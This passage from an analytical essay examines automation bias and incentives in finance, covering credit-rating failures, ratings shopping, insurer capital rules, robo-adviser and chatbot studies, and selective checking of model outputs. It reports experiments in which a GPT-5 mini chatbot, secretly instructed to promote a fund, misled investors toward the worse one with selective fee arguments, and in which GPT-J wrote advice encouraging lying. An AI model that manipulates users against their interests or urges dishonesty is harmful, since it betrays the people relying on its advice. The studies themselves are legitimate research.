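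Large bonuses could explain some of the purchases. However, if the managers had expected the bonuses to end, they might have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes than the analysts did, and they did not. They also made down payments of about the usual size, which suggests they were not trying to leave lenders with the losses.

This is good evidence against the idea that most of the industry saw a general housing crash coming and sold the securities anyway. It is weaker evidence about what the managers thought of the securities. They weren't subprime borrowers, so a manager could have believed that a house in Connecticut was a safe purchase while knowing that a pool of loans was full of bad ones. The study also can't show whether any of them made offsetting bets elsewhere, such as against housebuilders' shares.

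The findings aren't clear evidence of automation bias, because people don't use a copula model to decide whether to buy a holiday flat. They fit sincere optimism better. That optimism may have been motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence to favour the conclusion they want. Someone whose income depends on rising house prices has a reason to believe that prices will rise. The study measures what people did with their money, so it can't show how they formed their beliefs.

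### Why a generous rating suited the buyer

Rules often prevented investment managers from buying much below investment grade (a rating of BBB or better), and capital requirements gave insurers another reason to care about ratings. Before the crisis, an American life insurer had to hold capital equal to 0.4 per cent of a bond rated A or better, 1.3 per cent of one rated BBB and 4.6 per cent of one rated BB.

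Suppose an insurer has $100 million to invest. An AAA company bond pays 5 per cent a year, and an AAA tranche of a CDO pays 5.5 per cent. The insurer needs $400,000 of capital for either, but the CDO tranche earns an extra $500,000 a year. If a rating agency had rated the tranche BB, the insurer would have needed $4.6 million of capital. The generous rating therefore benefits the buyer as well as the seller, at least until the security defaults.

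A year before the crisis, one of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees said the "game" was to create highly rated tranches that paid significantly more than ordinary bonds with the same rating. The higher yield shows that the market did not regard the two as equally safe, and buyers could have followed that clue without any mathematics.

A fund manager who followed the clue and found that an AAA security deserved a BB rating would have to either give up the extra yield, and might then fall behind competitors for several years, or buy the security knowing that it was risky. This gave buyers a reason not to check, but it doesn't show that they failed to check for that reason. Some of them may have been just as careless about ratings that brought them no benefit, and none of the evidence above compares how the same investors checked welcome and unwelcome ratings.

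### Shopping for the best rating

Ratings can be too generous even if every agency is honest and every model is right on average. A bank that creates a security can ask several agencies for a preliminary view, then pay for and publish only the most favourable rating. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed how this selection inflates published ratings in their 2009 paper *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*.

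Suppose each agency's estimate of a pool's expected loss equals the true value plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. On average, the lower of two estimates is then below the true value by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, and the lowest of three is below it by 3σ/(2√π), or about 0.85σ. If the true expected loss is 10 per cent and σ is 2 percentage points, the lowest estimate the bank can publish will average 8.9 per cent with two agencies and 8.3 per cent with three.

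The bias grows with σ, so banks gain most from shopping for ratings on complicated securities, where agencies disagree most. It shrinks if the agencies make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the two figures fall to about 0.40σ and 0.60σ. An investor who knows how many agencies the bank approached can correct for the selection, but the bank has no reason to disclose the number. Accepting the published rating at face value is then a mistake, but it has little to do with computers, since the same bias would arise with three human surveyors.

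*Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If banks had simply published the most favorable of several honest ratings, investors could have protected themselves by insisting on two. When a bank asks three agencies and publishes the best two ratings, the stricter of those two is the middle estimate of the three, which is unbiased, so securities with two ratings should have been safer. The paper also finds that an agency raised its ratings above its model's results when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests that the agencies adjusted their ratings to win business, which is worse than banks choosing among honest ratings.

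The evidence on ratings shopping is mixed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that, among CDOs made of mortgage and similar securities, tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, especially if that agency was S&P, as would be expected if issuers shopped for ratings. Both results could be correct, because early downgrades and eventual defaults are different outcomes, and agencies may have revised some ratings sooner than others. Either way, the ratings failed widely, with more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities.

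### When regulators replaced the ratings

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the seller choose and pay for the risk assessment. American insurance regulators tried this at the end of 2009, before Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their own rules. The regulators stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for home-loan securities without government backing, and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses instead. A year later, BlackRock began doing the same for securities backed by commercial property loans.

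This removed the opportunity for rating shopping, but the regulators also changed how they set capital requirements based on risk. The new requirement depended on the expected loss relative to the security's value in the insurer's accounts. Suppose a security had a face value of $100 and a model-estimated value of $70. An insurer that had already reduced its recorded value to $70 had no further expected loss, so the security went into the safest class and needed capital of 0.4 per cent of that value, or $0.28. Under the old rules, a security rated CCC would have needed 23 per cent, or $16.10.

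Recording a loss that has probably already happened is sensible, but once an insurer had done so, the new system let it hold a very risky security with almost no capital against losses worse than expected. In a 2013 working paper, Bo Becker and Marcus Opp estimated that insurers needed about $3.7 billion of capital for these securities in 2012, compared with about $19.4 billion under the old system. Kathleen Hanley and Stanislava Nikolova also found, in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, that the reform reduced insurers' capital requirements.

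In *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry*, published in 2022, Becker, Opp and Farzad Saidi found that after the reform insurers were much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. The effect was stronger among insurers that were short of capital. There is some justification for this, since the old rules could have forced insurers to sell at very low prices during a panic. But insurers also bought so many newly issued high-yield mortgage securities that they crowded out other investors, which is harder to defend as emergency relief.

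## Do individual investors defer to robo-advisers and chatbots?

Individual investors often follow automated advice. In a 2026 experiment, a chatbot persuaded many of them to choose the worse of two funds that tracked the same index. It is harder to tell whether investors deferred to the advice, because most studies record their choices but not whether they checked the advice first. Findings are also mixed on whether people prefer advice from a machine or a person.

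Private savers have no analysts to ask, but they can get automated advice from robo-advisers and chatbots. A robo-adviser chooses a portfolio based on a customer's answers about age, income and appetite for risk, and may also buy and manage the investments. A chatbot usually just gives advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a recent survey of 836 British retail investors, in which 54 per cent had used AI to get information about investments and 43 per cent said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

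### Preferring, following and checking

A saver who chooses a robo-adviser over the adviser at her bank is showing a preference, which may just reflect the lower price. If she buys the fund it recommends, she has followed its advice, perhaps after reading the fund's documents and finding nothing wrong. If she buys it without looking at the fees, when a few minutes' reading would have shown her an identical fund at half the cost, she has failed to check the advice.

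Only a failure to check the advice is direct evidence of automation bias. Investors who prefer algorithms may still check everything, and those who would rather have talked to a human may accept a computer's answer because it is the only one available. Studies of financial advice often measure whether people prefer algorithms or follow their advice, then draw conclusions about whether people check it.

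### Confidence in an automated adviser

*Consumer Finance and AI* (Packin, 2020) surveyed 800 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent imagined investing either 15 or 60 per cent of their savings on a recommendation from either a "reputable stockbroker" or a "reputable online automated investment advisor". They then rated their confidence that the recommendation was the best possible on a five-point scale. Those with the automated adviser were more confident. Age, gender, education and politics did not explain the difference.

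Packin then told respondents that the investment had fallen by 30 per cent and asked how likely they were to use the same service again. Those with the automated adviser were again more favourable. If the two groups had really felt the same, a difference that large would have appeared only about 0.14 per cent of the time.

This may not contradict the research on algorithm aversion, in which people abandon algorithms after seeing them err, because the survey compares an algorithm and a stockbroker that have both lost money. Respondents may have lost faith in both, and the survey can't show how much, because it asked different questions before and after the loss. A 30 per cent loss also doesn't prove that the adviser made a mistake. If the whole market had fallen by 35 per cent, going back to the same adviser would be sensible.

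Packin concludes that reliance on algorithms is causing "the death of the second opinion". The survey is weak evidence of this because it did not ask respondents whether they would seek a second opinion. Each respondent rated a single adviser, so nobody chose between advisers, and nobody had money at stake. Packin acknowledges that people who find work on a website, as the respondents did, may trust computers more than most. The word "stockbroker" may also have made some respondents think of sales commissions, in which case the survey partly measured distrust of brokers.

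People also often neglect second opinions when no algorithm is involved. Packin cites US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau research that found that many home buyers do not compare mortgage offers and that this costs the average buyer about $300 a year. To show that algorithms make the habit worse, a study would have to compare how often people seek a second opinion after advice from a computer and from a person.

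### Forecasting share prices and handing over the trading

Experiments that ask people to make forecasts come closer to measuring undue reliance, because the researchers know how good the advice is. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, showed 288 students at Osaka University charts of a year's share prices and asked them to predict the price 30 days later. The students then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. The researchers told some students that their algorithm missed the true price by 4.9 per cent on average, and others that theirs missed by 18.4 per cent.

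Students who had not practised, and who could revise their forecasts freely, moved them 51.5 per cent of the way towards the good algorithm's forecasts and 46.9 per cent towards the bad one's. The difference was not statistically significant. Yet the students had the figures they needed to see that the bad algorithm was poor. Under the payment rule, a forecast that missed by 18.4 per cent earned 16 points out of 200, while one that missed by 4.9 per cent earned 151.

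They lacked a measure of their own skill. Other students first practised on ten charts and learned that they missed by about 8 per cent on average. These students moved only about 17 per cent of the way towards the bad algorithm, which was still too far. In another version, students had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's. Those who had practised and seen only their own results still chose the bad algorithm's forecast about a fifth of the time, and their average error rose from 6.6 to 7.8 per cent. In this version, practice also reduced reliance on the good algorithm from 62 to 48 per cent, although the students had just learned that it was better than they were.

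This is fairly good evidence that people rely on poor algorithms more than they should, but weaker evidence that they do so because the advice comes from a computer, since no group received the same forecasts from a person. The students who hadn't practised may not have known whether they or the algorithm would do better, and settling halfway between the two forecasts is a natural response.

Tse and colleagues summarise other investing experiments in which people were less willing to rely on algorithms. Önkal and colleagues found in 2009 that people forecasting share prices relied less on an algorithm's advice than on an expert's. Castelo and colleagues found that people relied more on a share-price algorithm when the researchers described the task as objective. In a three-week online trading experiment by Gaudeul and Giannetti, only a small minority of participants chose to rely on trading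 algorithms after trying them, even though the algorithms outperformed people.

Handing over a portfolio is a bigger step than adjusting a forecast, because the investor gives up control of each trade. Someone may therefore accept a robo-adviser's assessment of a share and still refuse to let it trade. But in a 2025 study by Merkle, cited by Greubel and colleagues, participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. Together, these experiments don't support a general claim that investors prefer machines or avoid them.

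### A chatbot with a fund to promote

Greubel and colleagues, at the University of Bayreuth, ran their experiment online in April and May 2026. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much of each 100 to put into an index fund, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70 per cent chance of rising by 30 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of falling by 10 per cent.

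The investors then chose between two funds that tracked this index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9 per cent of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3 per cent. If x is the amount invested in each period, the final value is

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The growth term is the same for both funds, so the fund with the larger product of the first two terms is better in every possible outcome. For someone investing 50 units, fund A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 and fund B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.68, so A is better. For someone investing 100, A gives 89.18 and B gives 91.18, so B is better. B becomes the better choice above about 66.7 units. The right answer does not depend on the investor's attitude to risk, which makes this a cleaner test than most investment questions.

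Some investors chose without advice. Others first talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had access to the amount they were investing and the funds' fees. The researchers instructed it to promote one of the two funds, selected at random, but gave it no arguments and did not tell the investors about the instruction. Without that instruction, the model had identified the better fund in 99 per cent of 1,000 test cases.

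In another version, the researchers presented the chatbot as a service of the investor's bank. A second participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Other investors talked to a human adviser who was paid on the same terms. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, but a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers.

The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

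| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Self-described financial adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent chose correctly. The neutrally presented chatbot therefore raised correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It had more influence than the ordinary participants, whichever fund they promoted. The comparison with financial advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to one. When both promoted the worse fund, the difference between them was not statistically significant.

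The unaided score of 63.7 per cent combines two groups with very different results. Fund B was better for people who had invested enough, and 87.7 per cent of them chose correctly without advice, compared with only 28.1 per cent of those for whom fund A was better. Most people in both groups picked B, perhaps because they looked for the lower management fee, as one might with a real fund. Good advice from a chatbot raised the score of those better off with fund A to between 74 and 86 per cent, depending on how the researchers presented the chatbot. Bad advice cut the score of those better off with fund B to about 48 per cent, which means that many of those who chose wrongly would have chosen correctly without the chatbot.

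### The bank's financial interest

Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but found no significant difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2 per cent of investors chose correctly with the bank's version and 34.4 per cent with the neutral one. Given the margin of error, the bank label could have protected anywhere from 0 to 9 investors in 100.

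The warning was also vague. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it. A recommendation of fund B might have benefited the bank at the investor's expense, or it might have benefited both. Sceptical investors had good reason to work out the answer themselves, but no reason to do the opposite of what the chatbot recommended. A more specific warning, such as "the bank earns £2.50 if you choose fund B", might have had more effect.

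Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasive chatbots led people to select more sponsored products. Explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

### Persuasion or deference?

An investor may choose the wrong fund by deferring to a chatbot without weighing its reasons, or by reading those reasons and being persuaded by bad ones. A reminder to examine the advice would do little for an investor who has already examined it and been fooled.

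The chatbot discussed the funds' fees in about 91 per cent of conversations, compared with about 81 per cent for human advisers. A chatbot promoting fund A to someone who invests 100 units can truthfully point out that A charges a third as much for each purchase. The investor has to combine both fees to see that this is misleading.

Greubel and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it whether the adviser was human. On a scale from 1 to 9, the chatbot's advice averaged 6.22 and the humans' 4.73. Controlling for this score reduced the gap in success between chatbots and humans from 12.2 to 2.2 percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant. This suggests the chatbot did better because it argued better. However, when the researchers also controlled for differences in language, such as how positive the tone was, a significant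 gap of 6.3 points remained. A minor weakness is that the same model gave the advice and rated it, although ratings by a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced similar results.

Other details are consistent with deference. Investors most often sent an adviser just one message, the minimum the experiment allowed, and only a small fraction sent more than three. They could have found the better fund themselves with two subtractions and two multiplications. Investors were only slightly less satisfied with the neutral chatbot when it promoted the worse fund (an average of 3.75 out of 5) than when it promoted the better one (4.08).

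They also had little reason to do the arithmetic. The payment rule implies that choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested all 100 units about 6 pence on average, and could not have cost anyone much more than 9 pence on average. A human adviser stood to gain £2.50 from the same choice. It may have been reasonable to accept the advice rather than spend a minute on the calculation, and doing so doesn't show that they would be as casual with a pension.

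The experiment can't settle the question, because the researchers did not record who did the arithmetic, and the chatbot and the human advisers used different words. The researchers could isolate the effect of the source by showing investors identical messages attributed to either a chatbot or a person, as Greubel and colleagues suggest for future work. They could also give some investors only the name of the recommended fund, which would isolate the effect of the argument. If the name alone worked almost as well as the full conversation, deference would be the better explanation. They could measure checking directly by recording whether investors opened a calculator on the page.

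### Adding a banker to the AI's advice

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment in Germany, comes closer to varying only the source. The researchers worked with one of the country's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a model on about 1.06 million past loans, and it correctly predicted whether a borrower would default in 73 per cent of test cases. Bank staff then assessed a set of loans, saw the model's risk ratings, and made final recommendations.

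In October and November 2021, the researchers approached customers at two branches and gave them €100 to invest in each of ten loans. Customers decided whether to invest in each loan, received advice, and decided again. A lottery selected at least a tenth of them to receive the actual result of one decision. Some customers received the model's advice. Others received advice that bankers had produced with the model, which the researchers attributed either to a banker using AI or to a banker alone. The main comparison, between AI alone and a banker using AI, covers 87 customers.

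Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker using AI than advice from AI alone. However, the two kinds of advice differed on six of the ten loans. On the four loans where the advice was identical, which give the fairest comparison, customers followed it 79.2 per cent of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3 per cent when it came from AI alone.

Yang and colleagues argue that the banker's presence mainly made customers feel more comfortable. The effect was stronger for riskier loans, where reassurance would matter more, and a follow-up online experiment supported this explanation. Customers don't seem to have followed the advice because they thought a banker and a computer together would advise them better than a computer alone, since they followed it about equally often when the researchers did not mention the AI.

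The bankers had not made the advice measurably more accurate. Seven of the ten recommendations that customers saw were right in each version. In this experiment, following the advice still made customers better off on average, so the extra trust helped them. With a bad model, the same reassurance would have led more of them into bad loans. Customers might also check the advice less if they assume a banker already has, but the experiment did not test this.

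These results are hard to reconcile with Packin's survey, in which people had more confidence in the automated adviser. The human advisers may explain the difference, since a customer in a branch of their own savings bank probably trusts its staff more than an imaginary stockbroker. The German customers also made decisions that could earn them money, which makes their behaviour better evidence than a confidence rating.

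The German result also gives some support to the view that the Bayreuth chatbot persuaded people with its arguments. The savings bank's AI supplied only a recommendation and a risk rating, and customers followed it less than they followed a banker. The Bayreuth chatbot, which could also give arguments, influenced people more than the humans did. But the savings bank study took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, and people may have become more willing to trust a computer's advice since then.

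### Real savings and professional investors

With real savings, a mistake over fees can cost far more than 9 pence. Over 30 years, €10,000 grows to about €43,200 at 5 per cent a year after fees, but to about €37,500 at 4.5 per cent. A saver who lets a chatbot steer them to a fund that charges half a percentage point more would therefore lose about €5,800. Larger stakes may make people more careful, but none of these studies tested that with real money. Packin varied the share of savings at stake and still found more confidence in the automated adviser, but the savings were imaginary.

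Real savers also learn more slowly. The Osaka students needed ten practice charts with the results shown to find out that they were better than the bad algorithm. A saver who sees one annual return from a robo-adviser can't tell whether it came from good advice or a rising market, because even a fund with excessive fees rises in a good year.

How much investors should trust a robo-adviser or chatbot depends on what they would do without it. Research that Greubel and colleagues review suggests that following a language model's advice could move many households closer to standard recommendations for saving over a lifetime, but that such models may give too much weight to a customer's risk tolerance and too little to other relevant facts. Someone who would otherwise leave everything in a current account may still gain from following imperfect advice without checking it. Human advisers have conflicts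 of interest too. In India, insurance agents working on commission recommended policies that were worse than an available alternative in every respect.

The evidence on professional investors is thinner. The financial advisers in the Bayreuth experiment gave advice rather than received it, so their results don't show how a fund manager would respond to a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from the 27 German bankers who saw the model's risk ratings before making their final recommendations. They moved towards the model's recommendation but still departed from it 30 per cent of the time, which fits the earlier finding that experienced forecasters discount advice.

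However, the researchers had deliberately made it harder for the bankers to defer to the model. They showed the bankers only the model's estimate of each loan's risk and withheld its recommendation, so that the bankers would have to think about whether to invest. A fund manager who receives a finished memo from a chatbot, with a recommendation and the reasons for it, has much less left to work out.

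## Do people check less when the model's answer pays them?

People probably do check less when the model's answer pays them, though the evidence is indirect. Weighing the effort of checking against its benefits can be enough to make it sensible to check unwelcome results more often than welcome ones. In a large loan experiment, people whose pay depended on repayment were less willing to see how an AI had reached its predictions. But they were avoiding evidence of discrimination, not evidence that a risk estimate was too low.

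### Four routes to the same approval

Suppose the manager of the bank's home-loan business gets a larger bonus when the required capital falls. She approves the new estimate of 0.5 per cent without asking why it is half the old one.

She may have calculated that a check isn't worth her while. It would take her staff weeks and might cost her the bonus, and if the 0.5 per cent estimate is too low, she will probably have changed jobs before the defaults arrive. Her reasoning is self-interested but sound, and she may have no opinion on whether the estimate is right.

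Or she may sincerely believe the figure because she wants it to be true, which is motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes wanting an accurate conclusion from wanting a particular one. People who want to be accurate tend to think harder and use the methods they consider best. People who want a particular conclusion also try to be rational, but they search their memory for facts and rules that support it and don't notice that the search is one-sided. Kunda argues that they accept the conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. The bank's model already comes with such a case, several hundred pages long and including a chart of accurate past forecasts.

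In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how people's wishes affect their checking. In one experiment, which Decision Science News describes, participants turned over cards to learn about a student. Those who liked him kept looking for a reason to say something nice, while those who disliked him stopped after a few cards. In another experiment, participants used a test strip that supposedly detected a health problem. Those who thought the result was bad news took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test. The test strip is fairly similar to a risk model, because users of either can't tell whether a result is right by looking at it.

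An old objection to findings like these is that unwelcome results are often surprising too, and it is reasonable to check surprising results more carefully. Most healthy people, for example, expect a healthy result. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s thought prior beliefs could explain all the supposed evidence of motivated reasoning. The same objection applies to the manager. If she knows that most of her borrowers have secure jobs, an estimate of 2 per cent would surprise her more than one of 0.5 per cent, whatever her bonus. Colleagues can also affect what seems plausible. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that people find it much easier to maintain a biased belief when all their peers share it, which may partly explain why so many securitisation managers bought homes shortly before the crash.

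A third possibility is wilful ignorance. The manager may suspect that the modellers left out the worst years but prefer not to find out, because she could then hardly justify approving the estimate. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this behaviour with a game in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money and the other has no say. In one version, the chooser knew which option paid him more but not how each would affect the other player, which he could find out for free by clicking a button. People often chose to stay ignorant, and there were fewer fair choices than when everyone had the information from the start. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on that paper, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, so a wish to impress the experimenters is an unlikely explanation.

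Finally, she may approve the figure because she can blame the model if the figure is wrong. *Hiding Behind Machines*, the study of blame mentioned earlier, let participants delegate a task to a person or an algorithm. The researchers programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room, so skill could not explain any difference in how participants treated the two.

People may also check less when they can blame the AI for errors. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report a study of more than 1,200 managers by the consultancy BCG. When the researchers presented an AI as an employee, managers found 18 per cent fewer errors and held individuals less responsible for errors and the AI more. The study compared ways of describing the AI, not ways of paying the managers, so it shows that responsibility may matter but not that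 money does.

### When it pays to check only bad news

Selective checking can come from calculated self-interest alone. The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate of what happens in any bank.

Let p be the chance that a model's answer contains an error, and c the cost to the user of checking it. A flattering error makes the risk look too low. Let b be what the user gains from such an error, for example through a larger bonus, and K the loss she can expect from it later, for example through dismissal. Assume that a check always finds any error.

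If she checks a welcome answer and finds an error, she gives up b but avoids K. Checking welcome news therefore pays if

p(K − b) > c

If she checks an unwelcome answer and finds an error, the true risk is lower than the model estimated, and correcting it earns her b. Checking unwelcome news pays if

pb > c

Suppose that p is 0.1 and that, in thousands of euros, b is 3, K is 4 and c is 0.2. Checking a welcome answer is worth 0.1 × (4 − 3) = 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 it costs. Checking an unwelcome answer is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which is more than it costs. She therefore checks only the unwelcome answers, even though each wrong welcome answer costs her €1,000 on balance.

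The result depends on how reliable the model is. With these values of b, K and c, she checks nothing if errors occur in fewer than about 7 per cent of answers, everything if they occur in more than 20 per cent, and selectively in between. The result also depends on how much of the later loss falls on her. She would start checking welcome answers if K rose above 5, and at 6 the two kinds of check would be equally valuable. If K were below 3, perhaps because she expected to leave the bank soon, checking welcome answers would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

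If a flattering error eventually costs the bank €50,000, a check that costs €200 is worth €5,000 to the bank on average. The manager ignores most of that benefit because the money isn't hers.

People differ in how much effort checking takes them and in what they stand to gain from it, so a bank's staff will probably check some welcome answers and fail to check some unwelcome ones. Suppose a model makes 10 welcome errors, which understate risk, and 10 unwelcome errors, which overstate it. If staff check 20 per cent of the welcome errors and 80 per cent of the unwelcome ones, they correct 2 welcome errors and 8 unwelcome ones, leaving 8 welcome and 2 unwelcome. The bank will then tend to underestimate risk, even though the model was unbiased.

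The review also halved the errors, from 20 to 10, so a bank that only counted errors would conclude that the review worked well. If staff had checked half the errors of each kind, 10 would still have remained, but the 5 in each direction would have roughly cancelled out.

Nobody in the example trusted the model too much, but to an outsider this would look a lot like automation bias, because people accepted most of the welcome answers without checking them.

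### Loan officers who avoided the explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether pay affects people's willingness to learn how a model works. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of default. The loans were real, for $10,000 each, and participants knew that if their response was drawn at random, it would determine what the lender did.

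Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by the AI and the other high risk. Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 participants, who could follow the AI and approve only one loan or override it and approve both. According to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

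Before deciding, many participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. Some explanations used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the facts about a borrower. Suppose an average borrower has a 10 per cent chance of default, and the AI predicts 20 per cent for a particular borrower. Her employment gap alone would raise the estimate from 10 to 16 per cent, and her low income alone would raise it to 12. The gap therefore adds 6 points if SHAP counts it first and 8 if SHAP counts it second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 7 points. Income adds 2 or 4 points, so SHAP assigns it 3. Such an explanation shows what the AI relied on, but not whether 20 per cent is correct.

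About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes a December 2025 version of the paper. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than those on fixed pay to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem reports that they avoided the explanation more often by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5 per cent, which implies avoidance rates of about 54 per cent for them and about 45 per cent for those on fixed pay.

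The effect depended on what people expected the explanation to contain. The gap was largest, at about 10 points, when the description made clear that the explanation could be used to check fairness. It faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial. It almost disappeared when participants saw an arbitrary detail instead of the borrowers' race and gender (the registered plan used whether a phone number was odd or even). A general dislike of reading explanations would not produce this pattern.

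When the explanation showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. Altiorem reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, which works out at a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent. The result held after Chan accounted for how accurate participants thought the AI was. Participants seem to have overridden the AI because they thought it unfair, even though following it was the most profitable choice.

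This fits wilful ignorance better than the other three routes. However, people whose pay depended on repayment may also have skipped the explanation because race and gender would not help them predict who would repay, while financial details might. That would produce much the same results even if they felt no guilt.

Chan also let participants punish others for following the AI. According to Altiorem, they took away 13.3 per cent of the earnings of people who accepted a biased recommendation and whose pay depended on repayment, and the penalties were 51 per cent higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part. The participants who avoided the explanation may not have expected the higher penalties, or they may mainly have been protecting their opinion of themselves.

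Chan's experiment is good evidence that money can make people avoid learning how a model reached its answer when the explanation might reveal discrimination. It did not test whether people avoid signs that a model has underestimated a loan's risk. Participants earned a bonus for repayment, which gave them a reason to want accurate predictions of default, and they did want them. The home-loan manager's bonus instead rewards a low risk estimate, whether or not it is accurate. Participants who skipped the explanation also lost no money, because the AI's recommendation was the profitable one.

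### Explanations that people undervalue anyway

People may also neglect explanations when they have no reason to fear them. In Chan's second experiment, participants could earn a bonus by correctly guessing whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the borrower high risk, and the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn the main reason for the label.

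Participants then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years training full-time for a professional certificate. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant a lost job. Participants again said how much they would pay for the explanation.

The new information should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose that borrowers with this label default 70 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of the time if the label is due to a harmless gap. Before learning about the certificate, a participant should guess "default" whatever the explanation is, so seeing it can't improve the guess. Afterwards, the participant should guess "repaid" if the gap was the main reason for the label, and "default" otherwise. If the two cases are equally likely, seeing the explanation raises the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 70 per cent.

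On average, participants offered 25.6 per cent less for the AI's explanation, but those whom Chan first took through the reasoning offered 23.7 per cent more. Under Chan's registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), everyone answered the two questions in the same order. Boredom could therefore explain some of the fall, but it can't explain why the people who had help offered more.

The supervisor who learns that nobody verified the income of a tenth of the borrowers is in a similar position. Knowing how heavily the model relies on income is now much more useful, but the supervisor may feel that there is less left to find out. In the first experiment, more than half of the participants didn't look at an explanation. This is weak evidence of wilful ignorance, because many may likewise not have seen how an explanation would help. The difference between the two pay groups is better evidence,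 because Chan assigned people to them at random.

### Advice in favour of lying

If people defer more readily to advice that pays them, the same adviser should influence them more when its advice is profitable. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* with 1,817 participants, who each rolled a die in private and reported the result. A reported one was worth £0.50 and a six £3, though the researchers paid only a random tenth of participants. Nobody could detect an individual lie, but honest reports would average 3.5, and about 17 per cent would be sixes.

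Most participants first read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people wrote some of the advice, and GPT-J, an early language model, wrote the rest. The table gives the results for participants who did not know whether a person or GPT-J had written their advice.

| Advice | Average report | Share of sixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 21% |
| For honesty, from AI | 4.01 | 22% |
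| For honesty, from a person | 3.93 | 19% |
| For lying, from AI | 4.60 | 32% |
| For lying, from a person | 4.59 | 39% |

Participants lied more when advised to lie, but advice to be honest had no measurable effect. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made no significant difference, even when participants knew the source.

The AI's advice to lie may not have been more effective than its advice to be honest. Participants without advice were already fairly honest, so their average could rise by 2 points but fall by only about 0.5. The advice to lie moved the average 30 per cent of the way to its maximum. Equally effective advice to be honest would have lowered the average by only about 0.15 points, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out a drop of that size.

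The participants had also seen the die, so those who lied did so knowingly, not because they failed to check. They may have used the advice as an excuse. In the groups that knew the source, people who had read advice to lie later rated lying as more justifiable (41 on a scale from 0 to 100) than people who had read advice to be honest (28). Leib and colleagues warn that people may have adjusted these opinions to fit what they had just done. Participants held themselves more responsible for their reports than either kind of adviser, and they held AI and human advisers about equally responsible, so an AI was about as good an excuse as a person in this experiment.

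### Leaving the details to a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, let people delegate to AI a task in which they could lie for money. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for each point reported. Honest reports were worth 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes was worth 60. When people made the reports themselves, about 95 per cent were honest.

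Others had a simple program report for them. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to specify what the program should report for each number. About half were honest when they chose one of three sets of examples to train it on. About 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar.

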